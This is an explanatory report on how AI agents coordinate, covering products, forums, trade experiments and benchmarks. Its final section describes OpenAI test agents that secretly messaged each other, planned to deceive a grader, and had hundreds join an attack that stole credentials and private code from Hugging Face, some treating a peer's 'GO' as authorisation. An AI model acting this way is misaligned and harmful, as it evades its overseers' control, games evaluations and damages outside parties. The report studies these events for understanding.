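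OpenAI has two products of this kind, the first of which it announced in April in *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026). A team builds a workspace agent once and shares it, and the agent runs in the cloud, on a schedule or whenever a request arrives in Slack. One of OpenAI's own agents answers employees' questions in Slack channels and files a ticket when it finds a new problem. At the software company Rippling, a sales consultant built an agent that researches customers, summarises calls and posts a brief in Slack for every deal. Rippling says this work used to take each salesperson five or six hours a week. Every team can see how many times its agent has run and how many people use it. Totals across all customers would be excellent evidence of how common these agents are, but the announcement doesn't give them.

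The second product, dots, arrived on 29 September. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each dot runs on a separate cloud machine, where it can browse the web and use any of over 4,000 apps that its owner connects, and that the owner can reach it through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. Dots fit the claim about presence especially well because OpenAI designed them to work without instructions. A dot with no task looks for ways to help. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that during that time it can only read from its owner's apps, so it can't send messages or change anything. One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it.

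Ortiz (2026), a reporter who had rarely found agents useful, gives a similar account in *Dots opens up*. Ortiz set up a dot with little more than a click, gave it no further input and began to get notifications about things it had spotted, some of them impressive. In both cases agents acted without a prompt, as the claim requires, but the accounts come from individual users and describe agents noticing something rather than settling it.

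On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan. Cost had been an obstacle. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that the company had called dots "compute-heavy" a month earlier, and that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the more challenging everyday tasks. 송 (2026), in *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용*, reports that more than 100 million people now have a paid ChatGPT plan.

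That figure is only a rough upper limit on how many people have a dot. At launch, an administrator had to switch dots on for a company with an Enterprise plan, but OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes them as on by default. A company can therefore have dots without any employee having used one. OpenClaw is even harder to count because owners run their own copies and no single operator sees them all.

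### What owners approve, and whom the agents can reach

A team that builds a workspace agent can make it ask permission before sensitive steps, such as sending an email, editing a spreadsheet or adding a calendar event. The setting is optional, so companies using the same product can differ in whether a person approves these steps.

A dot's owner must confirm every purchase made through ChatGPT Wallet, the payment system that dots use, and neither the dot nor the shop sees the card number. Owners must always change passwords themselves. For other actions, owners define what a dot may do on its own, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). They can write rules that require approval for an action or block it. Actions that could affect an account or share information must also pass a check called auto-review, and a monitoring system can pause or stop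 the dot. An activity view lets the owner see background work and stop or redirect it.

Owners have less control over what a dot remembers. They can ask it not to use a piece of information, but according to 송 they can't yet delete individual memories, so an owner who wants to be sure the dot won't use the information has to delete the whole agent.

Some approvals also last longer than one action. OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams* covers a related assistant that people summon by name in a chat. In Slack, they may see a button that allows a requested level of access for a week, and someone who clicks it may not have to think about that access again until the week is over. A count of approval settings would therefore overstate how often people review what they approve.

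To message somebody else's agent, a dot mostly has to use channels built for people rather than for negotiation between agents. A dot can send an email with its owner's permission, and the recipient's agent may be the first to read it. OpenAI has announced that dots will get their own email addresses, but has presented these as a way for owners to forward messages to the dot or copy it in. OpenAI's *Using Slack in ChatGPT* explains how to create a task that starts when a new message appears in a Slack channel. Direct messages don't trigger such tasks. If two colleagues each set one up in the same channel, and posts by software also trigger the tasks, their agents could start answering each other, much as the three agents did over the thesis meeting.

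### Large groups, one owner

The most striking case of contact between agents is an OpenAI research project. In September 2026, the company published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science. If they all ran the whole time, that adds up to 880,000 hours, or about a century, of agent work.

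One company owned all 10,000 agents and could have switched them off, so the project isn't evidence about coordination between agents with different owners. The number of agents also doesn't show how much they communicated. There would be about 10,000 lines of communication if each agent reported only to one orchestrator, but nearly 50 million if every agent could write to every other. The project was also a single effort to solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics, so it isn't a guide to what most companies do day to day.

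*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), an August report for the Australian government, draws on consultations with people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that sell agents. Organisations had plenty of agents, but "multi-agent coordination by design is rare". They mostly used agents for internal work or for dealing with outsiders. The internal work, such as coding, research and scheduling, produced results that a person could review or a program could check. The agents that dealt with outsiders had narrow jobs and strict limits. Reid and colleagues had not seen any of the organisations deliberately connect agents in different parts of the business through an explicit protocol.

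The main exception was coding, where commercial products start several subagents to work in parallel. Some customer service systems also had more than one agent, but typically one agent sorted the query and passed it to a specialist agent, along with everything the customer had written. Often only one agent was active at a time. This counts as contact in a narrow sense, since the first agent's message determines what the second does, but there is hardly any back-and-forth.

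Another exception, which may be easier to miss, is that two employees' agents can interact through a shared document, calendar or code repository without anyone having planned it. For instance, one agent moves a meeting, and the other finds the slot taken and moves something else. Neither has sent a message, so a company that surveyed its software for multi-agent systems might honestly report that it had none.

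Reid and colleagues consulted few people. They thank ten for help with industry practice, and they call the result a snapshot of a fast-moving market. They also finished before Muse and dots came out. Still, the ten were in a position to know what their organisations had built, and such firms have little reason to understate their use of agents. Their account is better evidence about routine work than the many announcements of products that could coordinate.

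### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook is an internet forum for agents. Matt Schlicht opened it on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. Agents post, comment and vote there, while people are only supposed to watch. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, and Schlicht says they check the site about every half hour. It looks like the ideal place to find agents with different owners in contact.

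*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 2.6 million agents had registered on Moltbook by 12 February. Moltbook's own counter had reached 2,895,874 by 6 June. The site had gained 2.6 million agents in about two weeks, then fewer than 300,000 in the next nearly four months. It had verified a human owner for only 206,839 of the agents, about 7%.

In early February, researchers at the security firm Wiz found an exposed key to Moltbook's database, which listed 1.5 million agents but only 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. Two accounts that replied to each other could easily have belonged to the same person.

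Most of those 1.5 million agents also seem to have posted nothing. Li and colleagues used a public snapshot of 122,438 posts up to 4 February. If the snapshot missed few posts, at most about 8% of the agents had written one, even if every post came from a different account. Others may have commented or voted, but the number of registered agents is clearly a poor measure of activity.

Li and colleagues used software to sort the titles of 106,136 English posts by the agents into 150 clusters, then labelled the clusters by hand and grouped them into six themes. About 31% of the posts were about consciousness and identity, 22% about code and infrastructure, 18% about crypto tokens and trading, 8% about security, and 5% about helping people. The other 16% were greetings and community rituals. The infrastructure posts are the most promising evidence of useful contact between agents, because they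 included fixes for failed logins and broken schedules that other agents could have applied.

It is much less clear whether other agents applied them. The median post got two comments, although one got 20,209. Agents seldom reciprocated when another agent commented on their posts, and Li and colleagues found a few prominent hubs rather than pairs of agents in sustained conversation. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who found that a tenth of the posts received almost 97% of the upvotes, and Manik, who found language urging some action in 18.4% of posts. Judging whether those posts led to coordination would require knowing how many agents did what the posts urged.

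Li and colleagues sometimes treat agents' posts as a record of what the agents did. They describe agents that set up marketplaces, hire each other to collect data and pay in their own tokens, but they studied only posts, not wallets or completed jobs. One agent wrote that it had spent 48 hours building with other agents, which a language model can write whether or not it is true. Another wrote that it had just arrived and that "First thing my human asked me to do" was to find out how the other agents were doing. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent put socialising ahead of its tasks, but according to the post, its human had asked it to socialise.

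It is still disputed how much of the content on Moltbook people wrote or steered. Wired reporter Reece Rogers got onto the site and posted by hand, using the same commands as the agents. CNBC reported that each post or comment seemed to follow explicit human direction, and The Verge linked several prominent accounts to people with something to promote. At the end of January, 404 Media revealed that an unsecured database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Moltbook fixed this and later added a maths puzzle in garbled text, which a model can solve faster than a person can read it. However, a person can still give the puzzle to a model to solve.

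Most of this came to light within days of the snapshot that Li and colleagues used, so their data can't distinguish agents acting on their own from agents following instructions or people pretending to be agents. Moltbook shows that it is easy to connect a very large number of agents to one shared channel, but it is weak evidence that agents with different owners routinely get things done together.

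### Deals between different owners

Anthropic's Project Deal was far smaller than Moltbook but came closer to showing that agents coordinate across owners. Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, each of whom had $100 to spend. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. In each deal, agents with different owners reached an agreement by exchanging messages, and the goods then changed hands.

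All the owners worked for the same company, though, and that company designed the market, supplied the agents on both sides and provided the money. A seller who felt cheated could have complained to the buyer in person at work. The project makes it plausible that agents can handle small sales between strangers, but it was a temporary experiment and doesn't show that people regularly use agents this way.

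Ordinary commerce offers much larger numbers, but they mostly don't measure coordination between agents. 송 puts the share of Black Friday payments made through AI at under 1%, and those payments did not necessarily involve a second agent. The example at the British launch of dots was a Christmas dinner for six from the supermarket Tesco on a £60 budget. A dot can compare the products, fill the basket and stop just before payment. It uses the shop as a person would, so Tesco doesn't need an agent.

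Meta is working with partners including Shopify and Walmart on a Personal Agent Protocol, which would define how a customer's agent deals securely with a business's agent. The protocol was still in development in October. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, expects the market to move away from agents "attempting to navigate every digital experience like a human", which is how agents mostly shop now. She also expects uneven adoption, because some businesses don't want to give up their direct relationship with customers.

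Contact between agents with different owners may also be growing, less visibly, in customer service. Reid and colleagues observed that consumers' agents were starting to use services that companies had built for people. OpenAI gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a television its owner recently bought, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the owner approves, starts a refund request. If the shop uses an agent to answer such requests, two agents with different owners are settling a $300 claim, perhaps without the shop knowing that the customer is an agent. This seems to be the most likely way for such contact to become routine, since it needs no new protocol and no agreement between the two sides. So far, the evidence is an observation and a product example, and neither includes counts of how often this happens.

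Companies may also start to do business with each other this way. OpenAI is running pilots of specialist dots, which an employer gives their own identity and credentials for a single job. OpenAI has tested them internally on jobs including procurement and invoice processing, both of which involve other firms. But an agent that processes invoices may mostly read documents sent by people and ordinary software, so a successful pilot wouldn't necessarily mean that agents were talking to each other.

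Wide industry support for A2A has the same weakness. An organisation can back a protocol because it uses it every day, plans to use it, or has competitors that have signed up. Distinguishing these reasons would require a count of messages or completed tasks that records who owns the agent at each end.

None of these adoption figures measures pace, because they don't record how quickly anyone noticed a mistake or stopped it.

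| Claim | Best evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | More than 10 million people set up Muse in about six weeks, and a quarter of them used it daily | Logs over several months that separate what agents did unprompted from what people asked for |
| Contact | About 10,000 OpenAI agents worked on one problem for 88 hours, but Reid and colleagues found planned coordination rare in ordinary businesses | Counts of messages that changed what the receiving agent did, in routine work |
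| Crossing owners | Agents closed 186 deals for 69 people in Project Deal | Traffic or payments between agents of independent owners, outside an experiment |

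## How well do agents coordinate when they are asked to?

Planned coordination between agents may be rare in ordinary businesses because few have tried it, or because it doesn't work well. In 2026, several research groups tested the second explanation by giving agents a joint task and measuring how often they succeeded. The results depend heavily on what the agents have to share. Agents do well when they only pool their findings, but get in each other's way when they edit the same code. When each agent holds some of the facts, they often fail to reach a decision that one of them could have made alone.

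### Sharing only findings

Anthropic set 45 agents to search 15 open-source software projects for security vulnerabilities. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but they all had the same prompt and could post on a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each vulnerability was valid and new. This job is easy to share because an agent that misses a bug doesn't spoil the others' work.

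The group of agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million tokens. Anthropic's simpler method, in which agents search separate parts of the code without communicating, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million.

The comparison favored the group, though, because the separate agents had to stay in each project's core code while the group could look anywhere. About half of what the group found was outside the core code. Within it, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable per token. Much of the group's advantage therefore came from its freedom to choose where to look, which an owner could also give to separate agents.

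The forum may still have helped. Agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of vulnerability. The group missed nine of the 21 vulnerabilities that the separate agents found, so a company that wants to find as many as possible has reason to use both methods. The choice of model also mattered, since a group running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 vulnerabilities.

Dividing up the work seems to explain much of the gain in other fields too. Fortune (2025) reports on Google research in which a group of agents with a coordinator did 80% better than a single agent at financial analysis. A group whose agents each did a narrow job in parallel, with no coordinator, did 57% better. The coordinated group therefore did only about 15% better than the uncoordinated one.

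### Sharing a codebase

Programmers depend on each other's work much more than bug hunters do. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a browser-based text fantasy game. The agents had a forum, a shared code repository and 12 hours. Some groups got a prompt that only told them to form teams, others got a list of roles such as programmers and play testers, and others had one agent as chief executive.

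The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran at unplayable speeds, and their interfaces were baffling. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games, so the games are little help in judging coordination, and the record of how the agents worked is more useful.

An agent that wants to change the main version of the code opens a *pull request*, which someone then has to merge. In groups of 80, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and agents running Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. For both models, the proportion of pull requests merged fell steeply as the groups grew.

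Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but they avoided conflicts mostly by hardly working together. Anthropic measured how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents, and for these two models the typical agent wrote nearly all of it itself. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its requests while also sharing a fair amount of code, and even its sharing was low in absolute terms.

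Agents that keep to separate files may still be coordinating well. Human teams also divide up code so that people don't interfere with each other's work. This works as long as the pieces fit together at the end, which a count of merged requests doesn't measure.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents coordinate when asked to. Two agents get separate requests for the same codebase, as if two developers had each asked for something without telling the other. In 85 of the 155 pairs of requests, the obvious ways to carry them out clash. For instance, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters and the other wants it in descending order, so both agents rewrite the same line. A single line could do both, but neither agent's version does. In the other 70 pairs, the two pieces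 of code have to work together, and they fail if, for example, one produces a list while the other expects a dictionary.

The following results are for Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 pairs of requests that clash and 35 pairs that have to fit together. A pair counts as a success if the final code satisfies both requests.

| Arrangement | Success, requests that clash | Success, requests that must fit | Cost when requests clash (one agent = 1) |
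|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Two at once, aware of each other but unable to communicate | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Two at once, with free messaging through a shared file | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| Two at once, with inboxes and instructions to settle each change first | 32% | 77% | 2.23 |
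| Two at once, with messaging and a copy of the other's request | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |

Six combinations of open-weight models and coding software showed a similar drop on the full set, from 60% to 19% on requests that clash and from 72% to 53% on requests that must fit. The agents' programming ability doesn't explain the drop. When Mediratta and colleagues let agents debug their code against the tests, a single Opus agent succeeded on 98% of the pairs of requests that clash, but two agents, each with its own tests, succeeded on 38%.

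Messaging helped surprisingly little. Most conversations about clashing requests (88%) dealt with the code in dispute, and 59% reached a concrete agreement. But agents checked for messages mainly at the start and end of a turn. They left about a third of the messages unread, and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. Some pairs agreed on a correct design and still failed, because they used different quotation marks or because each agent left the merging to the other.

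Giving each agent a copy of the other's request worked much better. When the requests clashed, the agents decided who would write the disputed code in 85% of these conversations. Those runs succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. Sometimes one agent did both jobs while the other withdrew. Again, the agents did best when they avoided working on the same thing.

Taking turns was nearly as good and much cheaper, but the second agent still overwrote the first one's work in 23% of hand-offs on clashing requests. Letting agents see the edit history doubled the rate of overwriting across clashing and non-clashing requests, from 15% to 30%, apparently because they took the other agent's changes for mistakes. Taking turns still makes sense for two owners who can wait an hour, but with a hundred owners the queue would be too long.

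Companies have settled on something similar. Yan, who works at the coding company Cognition, writes that its successful systems let several agents contribute ideas but only one write the code. Yan adds that most designs in which many agents write in parallel still see little use.

The best evidence against this pessimism comes from *Agensh* (2026), a system in which agents choose their own work from a shared workspace, without an orchestrator. On five very hard programming tasks with a six-hour limit, increasing the number of agents from one to 128 raised the average proportion of tests passed from 19% to 29%. On one of the tasks, 1,024 agents reached 55%, compared with 34% for a single agent. Large groups can therefore build one piece of software together and get further before a deadline than a single agent can.

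Using 128 times as many agents improved the average score by only half. These agents also had a common goal from the start, whereas those in the tests by Mediratta and colleagues had to discover that someone else had a different goal, as agents with different owners would usually have to do.

### Reaching one decision

When agents have to make a decision together, they can't divide it up and each work in their own files. Anthropic tested this kind of task with groups of four agents, which discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. The facts given to all four agents favoured the wrong option. The facts favouring the right one were spread among them, so each agent had to mention what only it knew and the others had to take it seriously.

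Groups running Claude Mythos 5 scored highest, at about 85%. No other model scored above 36% over its 400 rounds, while tossing a coin would have scored 50%. Human groups have the same weakness. People tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and those who know something else keep quiet or give in. The large gap between Mythos 5 and the other models suggests that better models can mostly overcome this weakness.

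*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a steadier improvement with less misleading tasks. The study took 32 small problems that a single agent could usually solve, such as finding a path through a grid, and gave each of two agents half the information. All 11 models did worse in pairs than alone. The weakest models' success rates fell by about half, and the loss was smaller for more capable models.

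Agents in the failed pairs tended to make up facts that neither had, forget to ask their partner, skip putting both halves together, or accept an answer without checking it. A prompt that warned against all four habits recovered a substantial part of the loss. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the loss is probably out of date, but the trend matches Anthropic's result.

### Scheduling a meeting

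Scheduling is closer to what people would want from a personal agent. Chugh and colleagues had OpenClaw agents arrange half-hour meetings for a professor and up to seven other people. All the agents were honest, and their prompts covered their goals, calendars and messaging tools but not how to conduct a conversation. A run counted as a success only if everyone agreed on the times and kept their existing commitments. The researchers ran each version ten times, so a single run changes the success rate by ten percentage points.

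In one task, each student wanted a separate meeting with the professor. When all the agents ran on GPT-5.4, they succeeded in every run with one or three students, but in only 60% of runs with five. The professor's agent usually assigned times in the order requests arrived. When a later student could make only a time that was already taken, the agent turned that student away instead of asking the earlier student to move.

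The other task was a single meeting for the professor and several teaching assistants. Here the results depended greatly on how the agents communicated.

| How the agents communicated | Model for the professor's agent | Success with three assistants | Success with five | Messages per run with five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One to one, with a separate memory for each conversation | GPT-5.4 | 50% | 30% | 242 |
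| One to one, with a separate memory for each conversation | Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 126 |
| One to one, with one memory for all conversations | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 50% | 237 |
| One to one, with one memory for all conversations | Opus 4.8 | 100% | 90% | 204 |
| Group channel | GPT-5.4 | 90% | 60% | 10 |
| Group channel | Opus 4.8 | 90% | 80% | 46 |

The zeros for Opus 4.8 are mostly due to the harness. The professor's agent often began by asking everyone when they were free, which is sensible. But when it replied to one assistant, it couldn't see what the others had told it, so it never combined the answers. In some runs the agents kept repeating the same exchanges, and in others the assistants ended up with different times. GPT-5.4 was more likely to begin by proposing a time, which works without shared memory if the time happens to suit everyone.

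Giving the professor's agent one memory for all its conversations raised Opus's success rate with seven assistants from 0% to 90%, without any change to the model. The shared memory also created a privacy problem. In the task with separate meetings, the agent began sending students updates about meetings that didn't involve them.

The group channel helped mainly by reducing the number of messages. Its failures came largely from the timing problem that sent the professor and the examiner to different meetings. One professor's agent repeatedly asked for availability that an assistant had already given.

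The long exchanges of thanks between GPT-5.4 agents seem to be a quirk of particular models. When Opus 4.8 acted for the professor, the average number of messages to book one meeting fell from 162 to 19. Such exchanges apparently continue only when both agents are very polite. An owner chooses only one of the two agents, so whether that agent wastes time may depend on the model the other owner chose.

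### Agents left to run for weeks

All of these tasks have a clear end. Other researchers have left agents to decide for themselves what to do, and watched them for much longer.

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated a Nepalese lakeside town with 100 agents and 762 businesses. The agents worked shifts, bought food and chatted. Some owned businesses and could set prices and wages. Most runs covered two simulated weeks, and one covered 26 weeks.

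Little of the money that came into the town circulated. When 12 times as many tourists arrived, business revenue rose 4.6-fold, but wages rose only 3%, which could be due to chance. Owners changed about 0.3% of their menu prices. When the researchers gave 20 randomly chosen agents 5,000 rupees each, the agents still had 97% of the money thirteen days later. People typically spend between a fifth and a half of such a windfall.

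The experiment leaves open whether agents can run an economy together. Agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times in some 28,000 tool calls per run, and Regmi and colleagues didn't test whether a reminder to consider prices and wages would have changed this. The main results come from two small models, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-oss-20b. Replacing the first with the second changed every outcome the researchers measured, so a stronger model might well produce a different economy.

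At least 94% of the agents' invitations to talk in the town failed, but this figure is misleading because the main cause was a software limit on how many conversations could take place. The agents' own failing was that they kept sending invitations after being told plainly that they were already in too many conversations, a message they received nearly 4,000 times in one run.

The AI Village is less controlled but more realistic. The research group AI Digest gives agents from several companies their own computers, internet access and a group chat, then sets them goals such as raising money for charity. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that 19 models worked on 16 goals between April and December 2025. With some help from people in the chat, they raised $2,000 for charity and got 23 people to attend an event in a San Francisco park.

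Being in a group sometimes helped the agents. When they competed to win at computer games, they told each other which games they were beating, and those who switched to the same games scored higher than they would have alone. But the group also wasted more than eight hours on a contact list of 93 people that OpenAI's o3 had invented. In a few trials, AI Digest gave a single agent a goal that the village had worked on, and it was typically "similarly effective to the whole village". Tekofsky warns that the village isn't a controlled experiment, but the result is still notable because the village had about ten agents by the end of the year.

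The village has since grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes agents that write guides for newcomers but never point newcomers to them, and that record lessons but later relearn them from scratch. The agents can now search the village's history, but they still don't routinely use the records in their work.

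In 2026 the agents tried fundraising again and collected only $510. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes this mostly to a lack of interest from people, who had been the main donors in 2025 and could no longer join the chat. The new agents were more capable and made several websites and a promotional video. But they did most of their promotion to other AI agents, which did very little for the charity. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

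### Do the results carry over?

The controlled tests probably make agents look worse than they would in practice. Researchers designed several of the tasks to make coordination difficult. Mediratta and colleagues discarded any pair of requests that agents could satisfy without coordinating, and they say that their results don't predict how often requests conflict in practice. Most meetings are also easier to schedule than one for people with almost no free time in common. None of these tests used GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the newest models may do better.

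In other ways the tests were too easy. Almost all the agents were honest, the groups facing a single decision were small, and someone could check the result against a known right answer. The tests also ended quickly. In the simulated town, the ranking of agents by wealth seemed almost fixed after two weeks (a correlation of 0.96 with the starting order), but the correlation was only 0.75 in the one run that lasted 26 weeks. How well a group of agents works together may similarly improve or worsen over several months.

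Trials with real owners are the best test of how well agents coordinate, and the two largest went fairly well. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents made 186 deals without following a set negotiating procedure or asking their owners to approve anything. Owners rated the deals at about 4 on a scale where 4 meant perfectly fair to both sides, though one owner got a snowboard identical to the one they already had.

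Agents can close a deal without getting good terms for their owners. In parallel runs with no real exchange of goods, some owners were represented by a weaker model. The same seller's broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Claude Opus 4.5 was selling, and for $38 when the smaller Haiku 4.5 was. Owners with the weaker model generally didn't notice they had done worse. Counting completed deals, or even surveying owners about their satisfaction, would therefore overstate how well the agents represented their owners.

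The other trial took place in June 2026 at a month-long gathering in California. According to Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, participants' 239 personal agents negotiated with each other over whether their owners should meet. They held 11,593 negotiations, and 82% ended within two exchanges. The agents then suggested 572 introductions, of which people accepted 147, or about a quarter. A typical successful negotiation took 4.9 seconds, but 20 hours passed between the discovery of a match and both people agreeing to it.

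Here agents with different owners did negotiate with each other, and in far greater numbers than in Project Deal. But the setting was very undemanding, because one company's platform handled all the negotiations, a bad suggestion could at worst lead to an awkward meeting over coffee, and people made the final decision. The organisers chose personal agents over one central AI for the whole village, so it is unclear whether thousands of negotiations found better matches than a single program with everyone's profile would have.

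In both trials, agents dealt with each other in pairs, and either agent could say no and move on. Neither had to combine facts from five others or fit its work into theirs. This probably explains why the trials went better than the group meetings and the shared codebase, although those also involved agents acting for different people.

These results give mixed support to the claim about contact. They leave little doubt that agents can exchange messages and act on the replies. But an owner who controls all the agents can usually get better results by giving one agent all the facts, letting only one agent write, or keeping agents in separate files. As models improve, some, such as Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, coordinate better, but a single agent can also do more by itself. In well-engineered systems, agents with the same owner may therefore exchange fewer messages, except on huge tasks with a deadline.

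Different owners usually don't have that option. For them, the results suggest that simple two-party business such as sales, refunds and introductions is already feasible, but that a project on which ten firms' agents have to reach decisions together would be much harder. The jump from 0% to 90% in the scheduling test shows how quickly that could change, but it relied on one professor's agent that every assistant trusted, and competing firms may not have an agent they all trust.

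## What happened when OpenAI's test agents coordinated unnoticed?

In all of those trials, people had set up the agents to deal with each other. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI coordinated on a much larger scale, although the company meant to keep them apart. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Without being told to, about 1,200 of the test agents found a way to write to one another and sent over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

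*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the agents worked together. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day.

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to use it to retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Some of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI had also given some agents enough computing budget to run for days. The group therefore formed mostly among agents that were stuck and had plenty of time.

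### How the agents found each other

Each agent had its own isolated machine, but they all got software packages from one internal service, where they could see traces of each other's activity and leave text for others to read. Late on 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Other stuck agents found the message while searching the service for a way around their own tasks. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Over the whole period up to 13 July, the average was almost ten messages and files a minute.

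About 95% of the agents in the attack ran a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI also confirms that it trains its frontier models to communicate through a special collaboration tool. Epoch AI's prediction about training was therefore correct, at least for OpenAI.

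The tool wasn't available in these tests. OpenAI's explanation is that the models had learned from training with it that working with other agents helps, and improvised when they didn't have it. OpenAI also reviewed one of the research model's training runs and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common as training went on.

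### Assignments and working rules

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same impossible task arrived. It had a much larger budget, so PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and handed over the work. The second agent soon became the group's main coordinator. It noted that too many agents were duplicating work and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, which often passed parts of the work on to others. When Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

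The group didn't depend on it, though. Even while it was active, it sent only about a tenth of the assignments on the board, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. Most messages weren't assignments. About 37,000 shared information or ideas, and another 19,000 were questions or requests.

Much of this effort was pointless. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and took it to mean that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had got the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. They spread this mistake through the board as quickly as they spread useful discoveries. Most of the coordinator's assignments were about deceiving the nonexistent grader, and the attack on Hugging Face was largely a search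 for information about it.

Agents also developed rules for using shared files and machines, which one agent could easily ruin for the rest. They used HOLD to tell others to wait, STOP to tell them to stop, and VETO to block a proposal. They also made particular agents responsible for particular items.

In one case, a shared file disappeared and the agent in charge of it didn't respond. A teammate had a copy, but hesitated to break the rule that only one agent could write there. It looked up how the group had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown to give the others time to veto, and then restored the file. The agent in charge later thanked it.

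Other cases went worse. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody replied. An agent midway through a longer turn would not have seen the proposal in time. Another agent complained that a teammate kept blocking a queue and had ignored requests to pause. Agents in the controlled tests had similar trouble when they shared a codebase.

The rules also let some agents influence others, though nobody had granted them that power. One agent stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't cover that. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued.

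The agents kept improving how they exchanged messages. When the main list of messages became too long to read comfortably, one agent created a personal inbox, but nobody wrote to it. Another agent had the same idea about five hours later, and this time others adopted it. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. As with A2A's signed agent cards, a signature didn't prove that the writer had any authority. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

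Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run. This is plausible, since some milestones required one agent to collect information that only others could use. But nobody tested it by giving the same computing budget to agents that couldn't communicate.

### Agents that risked their own task

To learn about the grader, an agent sometimes had to try something that could crash its own machine or make its task unsolvable, and the result would help only the other agents. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to volunteer. On 9 July, one agent agreed to such an experiment, promised to report back and never posted again. The other agents warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

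Some volunteers needed persuading. One had promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent replied that its own score was already lost and that the result would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent wrote in its reasoning that its "gut" was against taking part but that fairness required it, and it apparently went ahead.

The volunteers usually had little to lose, though many agents wrote that they wanted to help their "peers" or the "collective". Many volunteers had already seen their flag in a way they expected the grader to punish, so they thought they were unlikely to pass anyway. Others had almost run out of budget. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting its answer, because it thought the risk to its score was too high. There were exceptions, such as an agent that agreed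 to end its run early despite having a very large budget left, although it too thought its chances were poor.

### How quickly newcomers joined

Early on 11 July, an agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers, and another posted the method on the board. About 20% of the agents active there were taking part in the attack at that point, rising to over 90% by the afternoon. The agents eventually gained control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

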